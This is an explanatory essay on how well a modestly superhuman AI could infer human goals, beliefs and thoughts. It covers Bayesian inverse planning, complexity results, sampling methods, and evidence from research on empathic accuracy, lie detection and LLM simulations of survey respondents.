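# How hard is it for a modestly superhuman AI to infer what other agents intend?

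## What does inferring an intention involve?

Inferring an intention means working out, from what an agent says and does, what it is currently trying to bring about. People do this all day, mostly without noticing. For example, a woman walking down a street stops, turns round and runs back the way she came. She may have changed her mind about where she was going, she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand, or she may be someone who wanders about on the way to her destination. Her movements are the same in all three cases, so an observer needs other information to tell which explanation is right. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses this scene to introduce what has become the standard formal account of how people make such guesses.

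Someone who sees a woman post a letter might want to know what she will do next, what she intends right now, or what she values, and these are different tasks. A neighbour who has seen her catch the 8:10 train every weekday for a year can predict very well what she will do tomorrow morning without knowing why she goes. Somebody who knows that she wants coffee may still not know which café she will pick. Posting the letter shows that she intends it to reach someone, but not whether she is acting from affection or duty. Values are what an agent cares about across situations, including ones it has never faced, so one errand is little evidence of them. Baker and colleagues make a similar distinction. In their general scheme, a person's preferences hold across situations, while each new situation gives rise to new goals and beliefs.

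Inferring an intention relies on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to a 1978 paper by Premack and Woodruff and splits the ability into two steps. The observer first decides whether there is a mind worth modelling and how deeply to model it (only what the other agent thinks, or also what that agent thinks the observer thinks), and then fills in what that mind contains. An observer whose model is too shallow may miss a deception, while one whose model is too deep may suspect friends of plotting.

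A modestly superhuman AI is better than the best people at most cognitive tasks, by a margin comparable to the differences among people. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, describes a similar AI, one that begins to exceed people modestly at almost all economically meaningful tasks. It forecasts that this stage will last years, if not decades, mainly because computing hardware and slow experiments limit the pace of research however clever the researcher is. The length of the stage affects takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. An AI at this stage would have to work with people, bargain with them and perhaps outmanoeuvre them. If extra intelligence does little to help it infer what people intend, its progress at this could lag well behind its progress in mathematics or programming.

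### Running a plan backwards

A satnav takes a destination and finds a route. Inverse planning goes the other way: the observer sees part of a route and asks which destination would make it a sensible one. Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal), the prior, is how likely the observer thought each goal was before seeing the action. P(action | goal), the likelihood, is how probable the action would be if the person had that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the two numbers for each candidate goal, then rescales the products so they add up to one.

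To get the likelihood, the observer needs a model of how people choose. A model in which they always take the best option is too brittle, because a single clumsy step would rule out the true goal. The usual repair is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people take better options exponentially more often, but not always:

P(action | goal) = exp(−β × cost of that action) ÷ the sum of exp(−β × cost) over all available actions

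The parameter β (beta) stands for how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that the person picks the best option approaches 1.

Suppose a walker turns left at a junction. Before she turned, an observer thought she was equally likely to be going to the café or the library. Turning left gets her to the café in 5 minutes or the library in 8, while turning right gets her to the café in 7 or the library in 6.

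Let β be 1 per minute. If she wants the café, going left is 2 minutes shorter, and the chance that she goes left is exp(−5) ÷ (exp(−5) + exp(−7)), or 0.88. If she wants the library, going left takes 2 minutes longer, and the chance is 0.12. The priors are equal and cancel, so once she turns left, the café is 88% likely. Now let β be 0.1. The 2-minute difference has little effect on her choice, the two chances become 0.55 and 0.45, and the café is only 55% likely. The observer sees the same turn in both cases, but its conclusion goes from fairly confident to nearly a coin toss because it assumes she is less reliable at choosing the shorter route.

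Overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. An observer who takes β to be 1 when it is really 0.1 will be 88% confident that the goal is the café but right only 55% of the time. Underestimating β wastes good evidence, but it leaves the observer unsure rather than overconfident. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating β is particularly harmful when a machine tries to learn what a person wants, and that estimating β from the data helps to avoid this. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β from one human judgement to the next, according to how reliable each is likely to be.

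That paper calls the Boltzmann assumption the standard model of human decision-making, and there is a principled case for it. Suppose an observer knows only that a person's choices turn out well enough on average. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) proves that, of all the probability distributions that fit this fact, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, meaning it makes the fewest further assumptions. This is a good reason to start with the Boltzmann assumption but arguably a weak reason to keep it, because observers know much more about people, for instance that they repeatedly misjudge in the same direction.

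 *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes that case, and holds that accurate inference of preferences and values needs richer models of bounded rationality.

The other terms in the formula matter too. If the walker goes to the library nine days in ten, her left turn at β = 1 implies a 45% chance that she is going to the café, rather than 88%. The surroundings also matter because they affect how much effort an action takes. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, showed people the path of a dot that stood for a walker and asked whether the walker was trying to signal to someone overhead. The paths scored 4.64 out of 7 for communicativeness on open ground, but 2.99 when barriers gave the same movements a practical reason. A replication gave much the same result.

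### A walker with the wrong map

So far the walker knows the streets. Suppose instead that her map may have the times for left and right swapped, and that the observer thinks this as likely as not. With the bad map, someone who wants the library turns left. At β = 1, her left turn leaves four possibilities:

| | Map correct | Map swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the café | 44% | 6% |
| Wants the library | 6% | 44% |

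The odds on her destination are back to 50:50, and so are the odds that her map is right, but the observer has learned how the two are related. If she then asks a passer-by for the library, the observer can be 88% sure that her map is wrong. Even a one-in-five chance of a bad map would cut the original 88% for the café to 73%. To infer her goal, the observer therefore has to infer her beliefs at the same time.

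People seem to infer both what someone wants and what he believes from what he does. In an experiment reported in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), a student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it, looks round the corner, finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Observers concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

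Sixteen people judged scenarios of this sort, and the researchers analysed 73 of the scenarios. A model that inferred beliefs and desires together correlated with people's judgements at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version that assumed the student always knew the truth scored 0.72 for desires and −0.02 for beliefs. It failed on beliefs because it had no way to represent a false one. Its lower score on desires matters more, because it shows that ignoring what the student believed also distorts inferences about what he wanted. However, a simple rule based on his direction of movement matched people's belief judgements about as well as the full model did (0.77), but had the lowest correlation for desires (0.62).

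### How people read a moving dot

In the 2009 study, Baker and colleagues left out false beliefs and tested whether people infer goals by inverse planning at all. In the main experiment, 16 people watched 99 short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C, and a wall that sometimes had a gap. They were told that the dot was an intelligent alien on its way to one of the goals. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

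The researchers compared the average ratings with four models, which resemble the guesses about the woman in the street. One gives the dot a single fixed goal, so that any detour has to be noise. Another lets it change its goal along the way, and another lets it call somewhere first. The last is a crude rule that looks only at the latest step and bets on whatever lies in that direction. Two further experiments asked for judgements in hindsight and for predictions of a new path. These are the correlations with people's answers, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

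| Model | Goal, partway through | Goal, in hindsight | New path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the main experiment, the crude rule does nearly as well as the best model, because on most trials a dot that moves towards A is going to A, and seeing this takes no theory of planning. The models differ on a few harder trials, where the dot had gone round the wall instead of through the gap and its latest steps were equally consistent with A and B. On these trials the crude rule rated A and B about equally likely, but participants rated A almost twice as likely as B, apparently because a dot going to B would have used the gap.

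The new-path experiment separates the models more clearly. Its 23 participants saw example paths, some of which passed through the same out-of-the-way spot from different starting points, and judged which way the dot would go from somewhere new. When the detour recurred, they came to expect it again. Only the model with a stop on the way captured this. (The crude rule makes no such predictions by itself, so its 0.54 comes from an extended version.)

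All these correlations measure agreement with people's judgments, not with the truth. They are good evidence that, in a small maze with labelled goals, people reason roughly like a Bayesian planner, but they don't show how often people are right about one another's intentions.

### Three obstacles

Baker and colleagues note that inverse planning is significantly harder than planning. The difficulty is partly computational, since a goal may allow many plans and a full inference has to weigh them all. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2018) had 47 adults watch an agent collect coloured parts and guess what it was building. Full inverse planning correlated with their guesses at 0.765, against 0.916 for a model in which observers favour plans that are easy to foresee. The full model also fitted worse when the agent had more parts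 still to collect. Nakahashi and Yamada designed the tasks to make the two models disagree, so the gap may be a different size in ordinary life, but the results suggest that people simplify the inference when there are many possible plans. Greater intelligence reduces this computational obstacle more directly than the others, because a better reasoner can search more plans, although exact inference is intractable in some general settings.

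Another obstacle is a lack of information. When β is 0.1, a flawless reasoner who sees the left turn can put the probability of the café at only 55%, the same as anyone else who does the calculation. Ten left turns on ten days, with the same destination each time, would raise it to 88%. Greater intelligence helps somewhat, because a sharper observer may notice the library book under the walker's arm or think of the right question to ask her. But the evidence has to exist, and the observer has to be able to get it.

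The remaining obstacle is that the intention may be unidentifiable, because different minds can produce the same behavior. A walker who wants the café and has a β of 1 turns left 88% of the time. So does a walker who wants the library and has a β of −1, meaning she systematically prefers the worse route. No number of observations at this junction would distinguish them. Any observer would reject the second explanation, but only because of what they already believed about people.

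Someone who strongly dislikes losing time but chooses carelessly can behave exactly like someone who hardly minds but chooses carefully, because the formula uses only the product of the cost and β, which represents how carefully the person chooses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that β is therefore not identifiable without a calibration reward, a case in which the observer already knows what the person wants.

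The rival accounts all predict the same next turn at this junction, so an observer who only wants to predict that turn does not need to choose between them. The choice matters to anyone who wants to take the walker where she would like to go, and it matters most when inferring values, which have to cover situations that nobody has yet observed. Greater intelligence alone does not settle it, because thinking harder cannot separate hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. A more capable AI could, however, look for new situations in which the hypotheses make different predictions, or bring better background knowledge about people. Such a test is easy to arrange for a walk, since an observer could send her to the library and see how reliably she takes the short way. The equivalent test is much less clear for inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's whole reward function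 from its behaviour.

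## How much computation does inferring intentions take?

To interpret the walker's left turn, the observer needed to know how long each route would take her. That is easy at a single junction, but in a real city the observer has to find the best routes to the café, the library and everywhere else she might be going before it can tell how far out of her way a left turn would take her in each case. If her map may be wrong, it has to plan every route again using the streets as she believes them to be. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) point out that an observer who needs the optimal plan for every possible goal has to compute them all in advance, which they call deeply intractable for all but the simplest problems.

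The amount of computation depends on how much planning each goal takes and how many goals and beliefs there are to plan for. The number of possibilities can grow very fast. Suppose the walker has a list of errands, and the observer doesn't know which of them she means to do today. One errand leaves two possibilities, ten leave 1,024, and thirty leave about a billion.

### What makes a problem hard

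Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. If it grows like n², or any other fixed power of n, the growth is polynomial. If it grows like 2ⁿ, it is exponential, and each extra item doubles the work. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, give some example times, which imply a machine taking 100,000 steps a second:

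| Size of input | n² steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 millisecond | 10 milliseconds |
| 20 | 4 milliseconds | 10.5 seconds |
| 50 | 25 milliseconds | 357 years |
| 100 | 0.1 seconds | 4 × 10¹⁷ years |

The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly (in polynomial time). For example, drawing up a school timetable may take weeks, but anyone can quickly check a finished one for clashes. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

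PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The hardest of these, called PSPACE-complete, are at least as hard as any problem in NP. A typical one resembles working out whether a player can win a board game however the opponent replies. Even checking a "yes" may be slow, because the player needs an answer to every possible reply.

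Some hard problems are fixed-parameter tractable, which means that the explosive growth in computation depends only on a particular feature of the input, called a parameter. For example, the number of steps might be 2ᵏ × n², where n is the size of the whole input and k is the number of goals a person has at once. When n is 1,000, this is 32 million steps if k is 5, which is trivial for a computer, but about 10²¹ if k is 50. To know when inferring intentions takes a lot of computation, we therefore need to know which features of a situation have to stay small to prevent this growth.

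### Several goals at once

The models that Baker and colleagues tested on moving dots are all tractable. Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues (2010) prove this for the models with a fixed goal, a changing goal, and a goal with a stop on the way, in the supplementary material for *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*. In each model, the dot pursues only one thing at a time, perhaps as a step toward one larger goal, so an algorithm can work through the path step by step without trying every combination of goals.

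But people often want several things at once. Blokpoel's (2010) thesis gives the example of a mother who hears her son's stomach rumble. He goes to the kitchen, puts aside a sour apple and keeps looking until he finds a candy bar. She concludes that he is hungry and wants something sweet.

Finding the most probable combination of goals is NP-hard once the model allows any number of simultaneous goals, even if every variable has only two values, such as true and false. Blokpoel and colleagues prove this using 3SAT, a logic puzzle already known to be NP-hard. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is false", and the task is to find out whether any assignment of true and false satisfies them all. They construct an imaginary agent with one goal for each letter and one action for each condition. The agent performs an action only if its goals satisfy the matching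 condition, so any combination of goals that explains all the actions also solves the puzzle. A fast way of inferring such an agent's goals would therefore be a fast way of solving 3SAT.

Blokpoel and colleagues also identify two conditions that make the problem manageable. One is that the agent has only a few goals at once, to which Zeppi and Blokpoel add that each goal should have few possible values. The other is that one explanation is much more probable than the others.

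More observations do not by themselves make intentions easier to infer. The proof pads the record with actions unrelated to the agent's goals, which shows that a long record can still be hard to interpret. Informative actions could still make the inference easier by ruling out rival explanations.

### Messages mixed with other business

Some actions are meant to be understood. A driver at night may want to tell another driver that his lights are off, while she also drives safely and stays on her route. The other driver sees everything she does and has to work out what, if anything, she is trying to tell him. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2011), in *Intentional communication*, extend inverse planning to cases like this. They argue that how much computation this inference takes depends on the situation. They reject both the view that observers read intentions directly off movements and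 the view that the task is intrinsically intractable because any signal could have indefinitely many meanings.

Inferring what a sender is trying to convey is provably NP-hard in general. It becomes tractable if the sender has few practical goals besides her message and either has few things to convey or signals clearly. A clear signal isn't enough if she may also have many practical goals. For example, she may be driving and trying to warn the receiver. To work out how likely a warning is, he has to allow for every combination of other things she might be trying to do, and each extra goal can double the number of combinations. If she stops driving and concentrates on getting her message across, a clear signal is enough.

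The sender's task is NP-hard too, because she has to choose actions that serve her practical goals and also lead the receiver to the right conclusion. It is tractable if she has few practical or communicative goals and needs only a short sequence of actions. She can then check each possible sequence by imagining how the receiver would interpret it. An AI trying to make itself understood by people faces the same problem.

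These proofs assume that the observer sees everything relevant and already knows which goals are possible and how they affect behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge that working out what is relevant may itself take a lot of computation, and that their tractable cases require the whole scene to be visible. The hardness proofs are therefore more likely to hold in messier situations than the tractability proofs are.

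### Beliefs about beliefs

*Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2016) studies a task that involves beliefs but no goals. An observer knows the initial situation, watches a series of actions, and has to say whether a statement such as "Anne believes that Bob believes the keys are in the drawer" is true at the end.

Their model represents uncertainty as a set of possible worlds. Suppose Carol moves the keys while Bob is out of the room. The model must include one event in which the keys move and another in which nothing happens, because Bob will still think nothing happened. After each action, the model pairs every possible world with every event that could have occurred in it. Ten actions can turn one world into 1,024 if each action involves two events, or into about a million if each involves four.

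The task is PSPACE-complete. Van de Pol and colleagues find only one tractable case, in which there are few actions and few possible events per action, which keeps the number of worlds manageable. Limiting the number of people or basic facts does not make the problem tractable, and neither does shortening the statement.

Limiting the depth of the nesting doesn't make the problem tractable either. The problem is already NP-hard for statements only one level deep, such as "Anne believes that the keys have moved". People lose track of nested beliefs quickly, but van de Pol and colleagues note that this could be for other reasons, such as limited working memory. Once the possible worlds have been listed, checking a nested statement takes only polynomial time. A machine with ample memory could therefore follow much deeper nesting than people can, if the events themselves were simple.

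### What a thousand times more computing buys

Suppose the computation needed for an inference doubles with every hidden yes-or-no variable, such as whether a person has a certain goal or knows a certain fact. An AI with 1,000 times as much computing power as a person can then handle about 10 more variables, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the person can handle 20, the AI can handle 30. With a million times as much computing power, it could handle 40. If the computation grew only with the square of the number of variables, an AI with 1,000 times the person's computing power could handle more than 600.

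A much more powerful brain could check every combination of only slightly more variables. *How Difficult is it to Think that you Think that I Think* (van de Pol, 2015) uses a generous upper limit of 10¹⁸ basic steps a second for the human brain. If each step checked a different combination, the brain could check every combination of about 60 yes-or-no variables in a second. A thousand such brains could do the same for about 70.

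The same arithmetic applies to nested beliefs. If each level of "she thinks that I think" multiplied the computation needed by 10, then 1,000 times more computation would allow three more levels. The factor of 10 is only an illustration, and it may be far too high for simple scenes, since depth is not what makes van de Pol's problem intractable.

A more important objection is that this arithmetic accounts only for speed. A better reasoner might also find a better method, for instance by noticing early that most combinations are impossible. If this reduced the growth in computation from 100% to 10% per added variable, 1,000 times more computing would allow about 72 more variables instead of 10. NP-hardness leaves room for such improvements in particular kinds of situation, although it rules out a method that is fast in every situation if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed.

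### Are ordinary people worst cases?

Proofs of NP-hardness concern the worst cases, and the agent in Blokpoel's proof is built so that its behavior encodes a logic puzzle. Hardly anyone behaves like that, except perhaps an opponent who is trying to make their intentions hard to infer. People often work out what others intend in seconds. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the unrestricted models are too general, and that everyday situations must have some structure that keeps the inference manageable.

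Culture may provide part of this structure. Zeppi and Blokpoel examine the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki's proposal that people make one another easier to understand by imitating, teaching and enforcing norms. By their analysis, this works only if it has certain effects, such as making behaviour a less ambiguous sign of what someone wants or getting people into the habit of pursuing only a few goals at once. Sharing the same set of possible intentions isn't enough, because that set could still be enormous. Rituals that reduce the number of actions an observer has to watch have no known benefit by themselves.

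A modestly superhuman AI's advantage over people at inferring intentions should be greatest when there are too many possibilities for a person to consider but not too many for a machine. The participants in Nakahashi and Yamada's experiment seem to have simplified their inferences when an agent could be following many plans, and an AI might not need to. In easy cases, such as interpreting a bus queue, an AI that has learned the same conventions as people will gain little from extra computing power, because people already get these cases right. It also gains little in the worst cases, because they require more computation than it can do.

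Mergers and peace talks may be cases of this kind. Each party has several aims, some private, and each knows different things about the others. An AI that could track 30 of these unknowns at once might notice an explanation that a negotiator tracking 20 would miss.

### Sampling a few explanations

An observer can infer intentions without examining every possible explanation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues developed a method that keeps a limited number of guesses and updates them as new observations arrive. The method is a form of sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that approximate a probability distribution with a changing set of weighted samples.

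The method assumes that people don't plan the whole way to their goal. They look ahead for a while, carry out a partial plan and then think again. The observer can therefore do the same:

1. It draws a set of guesses about the agent's goal, all with equal weight. The main experiments used 10 guesses per possible goal.
2. For each guess, it simulates an agent with that goal and a limited budget for planning. This gives a partial plan, which may well be a poor one.
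3. When the real agent moves, the observer gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move and less to the others.
4. It extends a simulated plan only when that plan runs out or the agent ends up somewhere the plan didn't anticipate. Most guesses need no new planning at most steps.
5. If a few guesses come to hold nearly all the weight, it can drop the weakest ones and copy the strongest. It can also bring back discarded goals, or revise a plan from the point where it went wrong.

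At any moment, the method estimates the probability of a goal by adding up the weights of the guesses that share it. Because the simulated agents plan imperfectly, the method can recognise a goal even when the observed agent goes the wrong way or fails. In one maze, an agent picks up a key, sets off, then turns back to fetch another key that it needs for a second door. The method at first rates the wrong gem as the most likely goal, but switches to the right one when the agent turns back.

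Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared it with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which calculates in advance how an agent with each goal would behave across the possible situations. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when the agent was three-quarters of the way through, and the average computing time per step:

| Task | Possible goals | Correct: sampling | Correct: inverse RL | Seconds per step: sampling | Seconds per step: inverse RL |
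|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 2.55 | 0.16 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 0.86 | 154 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 4.15 | 63.6 |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 28 | 1,069 |

The taxi task has only 125 possible states, so the older method of calculating everything in advance takes little compute and works better than sampling. The server task has about 10³⁰ states, and there sampling is both far faster and far more accurate. The comparison somewhat favors sampling, because the older method often ran out of time before finishing its calculations, and in two of the tasks it did no better than chance. A version of the older method that knew in advance which paths the agents would take was more accurate than sampling at this stage in all four tasks, although nobody could use it in practice.

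The simulated agents also planned either optimally or in the way the method assumes. In a tougher test using paths produced by five volunteers, the method ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% with the blocks.

These results show that an observer can avoid much of the computation needed for planning, but the method had a list of at most 20 possible goals, so they don't show that it can avoid the rapid growth in combinations when an agent has several goals at once. If an agent could have any combination of 20 separate goals, there would be about a million possibilities, and making 10 guesses for each would mean simulating about 10 million agents. A practical system would have to choose which combinations to consider, and it might leave out the true one.

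### Learning the inference in advance

Another way to save time is to do most of the computation beforehand, during training. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict what artificial agents in small grid worlds would do next. After training on many different agents, the network could predict a new agent's actions from a little of that agent's past behaviour, without planning separately for each possible goal. It also learned to predict the behaviour of agents that had false beliefs about their surroundings.

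Training the observer takes a lot of computation, but it only has to be done once, and each later inference takes little. Experience similarly lets a shop assistant see at a glance that a customer is only browsing. An AI could use its training in far more cases than any person meets in a lifetime. But these quick judgements rely on the new case resembling the old ones. When it doesn't, the observer may have to go back to slow reasoning, and it may not realise that it needs to.

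### When approximation is hard too

Approximating the answer to a hard problem can also be hard. Blokpoel cites a 1998 proof by Abdelbar and Hedetniemi that approximating the most probable explanation is intractable in Bayesian networks, the general class of models that includes inverse planning. He adds that if people do approximate, the approximation is the better model of what they do, and researchers still have to show that it is tractable.

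Van Rooij and colleagues likewise expect their results to hold for answers within a small fixed distance of the exact one, but they only conjecture this for their own models. They argue that when sampling succeeds in simulations, the inputs must have had special properties that made them easy. A trained network has the same limitation, because networks of manageable size that gave the right answer in every case would amount to a fast solution to an NP-hard problem.

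This reply refutes the claim that sampling or learning could make every mind easy to read. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary people are hard to read, because the proofs about approximation are also about worst cases. If someone has a few likely goals and her actions clearly point to one of them, a person or a machine can work out what she wants with little computation. The amount of computation becomes a serious obstacle when many hidden goals and beliefs interact and the evidence leaves many combinations plausible. In those cases a modestly superhuman AI will probably do somewhat better than people, but extra computing power alone won't give it a large advantage.

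According to van Rooij and colleagues, many general models of learning and decision-making in neuroscience appear to be intractable in the same way as models of inferring intentions. Scheduling deliveries and searching for mathematical proofs are also hard in the worst case, but computers are still useful for both. The complexity results therefore give little reason to expect an AI's understanding of people to lag behind its mathematics or programming. If it does lag, a more likely cause is a lack of evidence about what people think and want.

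## How accurately can people's thoughts and choices be predicted?

Psychologists have measured how well people use the large amount of evidence they get about one another. William Ickes, who pioneered this research, studies what he calls empathic accuracy, the ability to infer the specific content of another person's thoughts and feelings. He tests whether people can identify passing thoughts rather than lasting traits, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy* points out.

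In a typical experiment, a camera records two people talking. One of them then watches the recording and writes down what she was thinking or feeling at particular moments. The other watches the recording, paused at those moments, and guesses what she wrote. Independent raters judge how closely each guess matches, and the score is a percentage of the points available.

Strangers score about 20% on average at inferring what another person is thinking, and close friends and married couples about 35%, according to figures from Ickes quoted in the psychologist Nicholas Epley's *Misunderstanding What Others Think, Believe, Feel, and Want*. These scores are low partly because the task is hard. Someone chatting about exams may be thinking about dinner without showing it in anything they say or do. Guesses are also scored only against the person's own report of what they were thinking, and they may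 misremember.

Friends infer each other's thoughts better than strangers do, mostly because they know more about each other. In an experiment with pairs of men, friends talked more than strangers and were more alike, but neither fact explained their higher scores. Knowing about each other's lives helped, especially when the other man was thinking about events somewhere else. Effort also helps. Klein and Hodges, in *Gender Differences and Motivation in Empathic Accuracy*, found that students of both sexes inferred thoughts better when they were paid for accuracy. An AI that never stops paying attention should therefore do somewhat better than people given the same recording.

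People also overestimate how well they predict others. Epley and his colleagues asked couples, who had been together for an average of ten years, to predict each other's answers to 20 questions on a seven-point scale. Partners got 4.9 answers exactly right on average, compared with 2.85 for random guessing, but thought they had got 12.6 right. Even if an AI's guesses were no better than theirs, it could have an advantage in a negotiation by recognizing when it was unsure.

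### Telling lies from truths

Lie detection is easier to score, because the researchers know who lied. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 papers and other reports, with 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 messages from 16 strangers. The messages lasted about 52 seconds, and half were lies. The judges had no training, no lie detector and no chance to check the facts.

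People judging whether a speaker was lying were right 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe the speaker. Their accuracy was only 50.5% with silent video, and higher with a written transcript. Judges who had seen the speaker before were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those who hadn't.

Psychologists disagree about whether some people are much better than others at detecting lies. In Science News' *Lie defectives*, Maureen O'Sullivan argues that researchers find large differences if they test the right people, such as perceptive police officers judging lies about crimes. But in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), Bond and DePaulo correct the scores for luck and estimate that the standard deviation of ability is less than one percentage point. If they are right,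 an AI whose advantage over people was about as large as the differences among them would be only slightly better at detecting lies. People may score alike, though, because they all rely on the same bad clues, in which case a different approach could do much better.

Statistical models do better. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, collected 144 samples in which researchers had tried to predict lying from two or more features of what people said and how they behaved. They estimate that such models would classify about 68% of new statements correctly. Accuracy did not depend on whether the speakers were students or highly motivated suspects, or on how many features the researchers used.

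The gap between 54% and 68% is probably the best available estimate of what better reasoning could add here, but it could be too high or too low. Hartwig and Bond point out that the models learned from many statements that researchers already knew to be true or false, all made in similar circumstances, which ordinary judges never get. But the review left out machine learning, so 68% is not an upper limit.

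Knowing why someone might lie can help far more than watching her closely. Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013), in *Overlooking the Obvious*, had students describe a school course they had loved or hated. An instructor told each student which opinion to give if she wanted to leave at once. If she gave the other, she would have to watch a clock for another 15 minutes. All 32 students took the easy way out, even when this meant lying. Other students then judged whether they had lied:

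| What the judges could see or hear | Correct |
|---|---|
| The description, with sound | 58% |
| The description, without sound | 51% |
| The instructor's offer | 97% |
| The offer and the description, with sound | 99% |
| The offer and the description, without sound | 76% |

Real incentives are rarely this decisive. Still, the judges in the last row could have scored 97% from the offer alone, so a better reasoner could gain about 20 points without any new evidence. Bond and colleagues conclude that people may ignore a perfect clue and rely on uninformative body language instead. Outside the laboratory, people who catch a lie rarely do so from the liar's manner, and usually hear about it from someone else, find physical evidence or get a confession.

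### The noise ceiling

These scores are better than they look if 100% was never possible. Suppose a woman answers a series of yes-or-no questions, then answers them again two weeks later, and only 80% of her answers are the same. The noise ceiling is the best accuracy any predictor could reach given her inconsistency, and it depends on where that inconsistency comes from.

If a person answers the same yes-or-no questions twice and about 80% of her answers match, the highest accuracy a predictor could reach is between 80% and 89%. The upper figure applies if she is equally consistent on every question, giving her usual answer 89% of the time. Two answers then match with probability 0.89² + 0.11², or about 80%, and a predictor who always picks her usual answer is right 89% of the time. The limit falls to 80% if she has firm views on 60% of the questions and answers the rest at random. Her answers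 still match 80% of the time (60% plus half of 40%), but a predictor can do no better than chance on the questions she answers at random.

Noise in this sense includes anything the predictor can't see. If the woman trusts people less after a bad night's sleep, somebody who knew how she had slept could exceed the ceiling, but more intelligence would not help a predictor who had no way to find out.

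*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024) used this kind of comparison. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model, GPT-4o, and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about attitudes and behaviour, as that person would. Its answers matched people's real answers 69% of the time. When the people answered the survey again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time. The headline result, that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the people were, is the first figure divided by the second.

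The simulations probably reached somewhat less than 85% of the highest possible accuracy. A person's earlier answer predicts her later one imperfectly, so a better predictor could probably score somewhat above 81%. The result also depends on the task. In economic games, where people decided how to share or risk money, the equivalent figure was only 66%.

### Averages are easier than individuals

If a forecaster knows that 70% of a town will vote yes, she can predict the result almost perfectly. With only that figure, her best guess for any one voter is yes, which will be right 70% of the time. Predicting an average takes much less evidence than predicting an individual because individual quirks largely cancel out.

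People show the same pattern when they guess what others think of them. In a set of studies that Epley describes, people predicted how members of their group would rate them on traits such as intelligence and friendliness. Their predictions correlated 0.55 with the group's average rating but only 0.13 with the ratings of particular members, so they had a fair idea of how the group saw them overall but almost no idea which members thought what.

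Language models are now good at predicting how people respond on average. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt et al., 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. GPT-4's predictions of how much each treatment would change people's answers had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. *AI Behavioral Science* (Jackson, Mei et al., 2025) is similarly positive about simulated participants, but notes doubts about whether they vary in the way real people do.

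*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng et al., 2025) tested how well digital twins predict differences between people. A digital twin is a language model that uses a detailed record of one person to answer as that person would. The researchers ran 19 studies on a panel of Americans and their twins, and compared 164 outcomes. Across people, the twins' answers correlated with the real ones at only about 0.2, and varied less than the real ones did. Adding detailed personal information made the twins better at predicting who would score higher than whom, but hardly better at predicting exact answers or averages.

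A correlation of 0.2 and a score of 85% are compatible because they measure different things. Most people give the same answer to many survey questions, so a simulation can often match a person's answers while capturing little of what sets her apart. In Park's study, simulations given only a person's age, sex, race and political views already scored 71%, and adding the interview raised this to 85%. Answers that everyone shares don't raise the correlation. Peng's studies also included unfamiliar tasks, for which the personal record may have been of little use. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

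### Centaur and its critics

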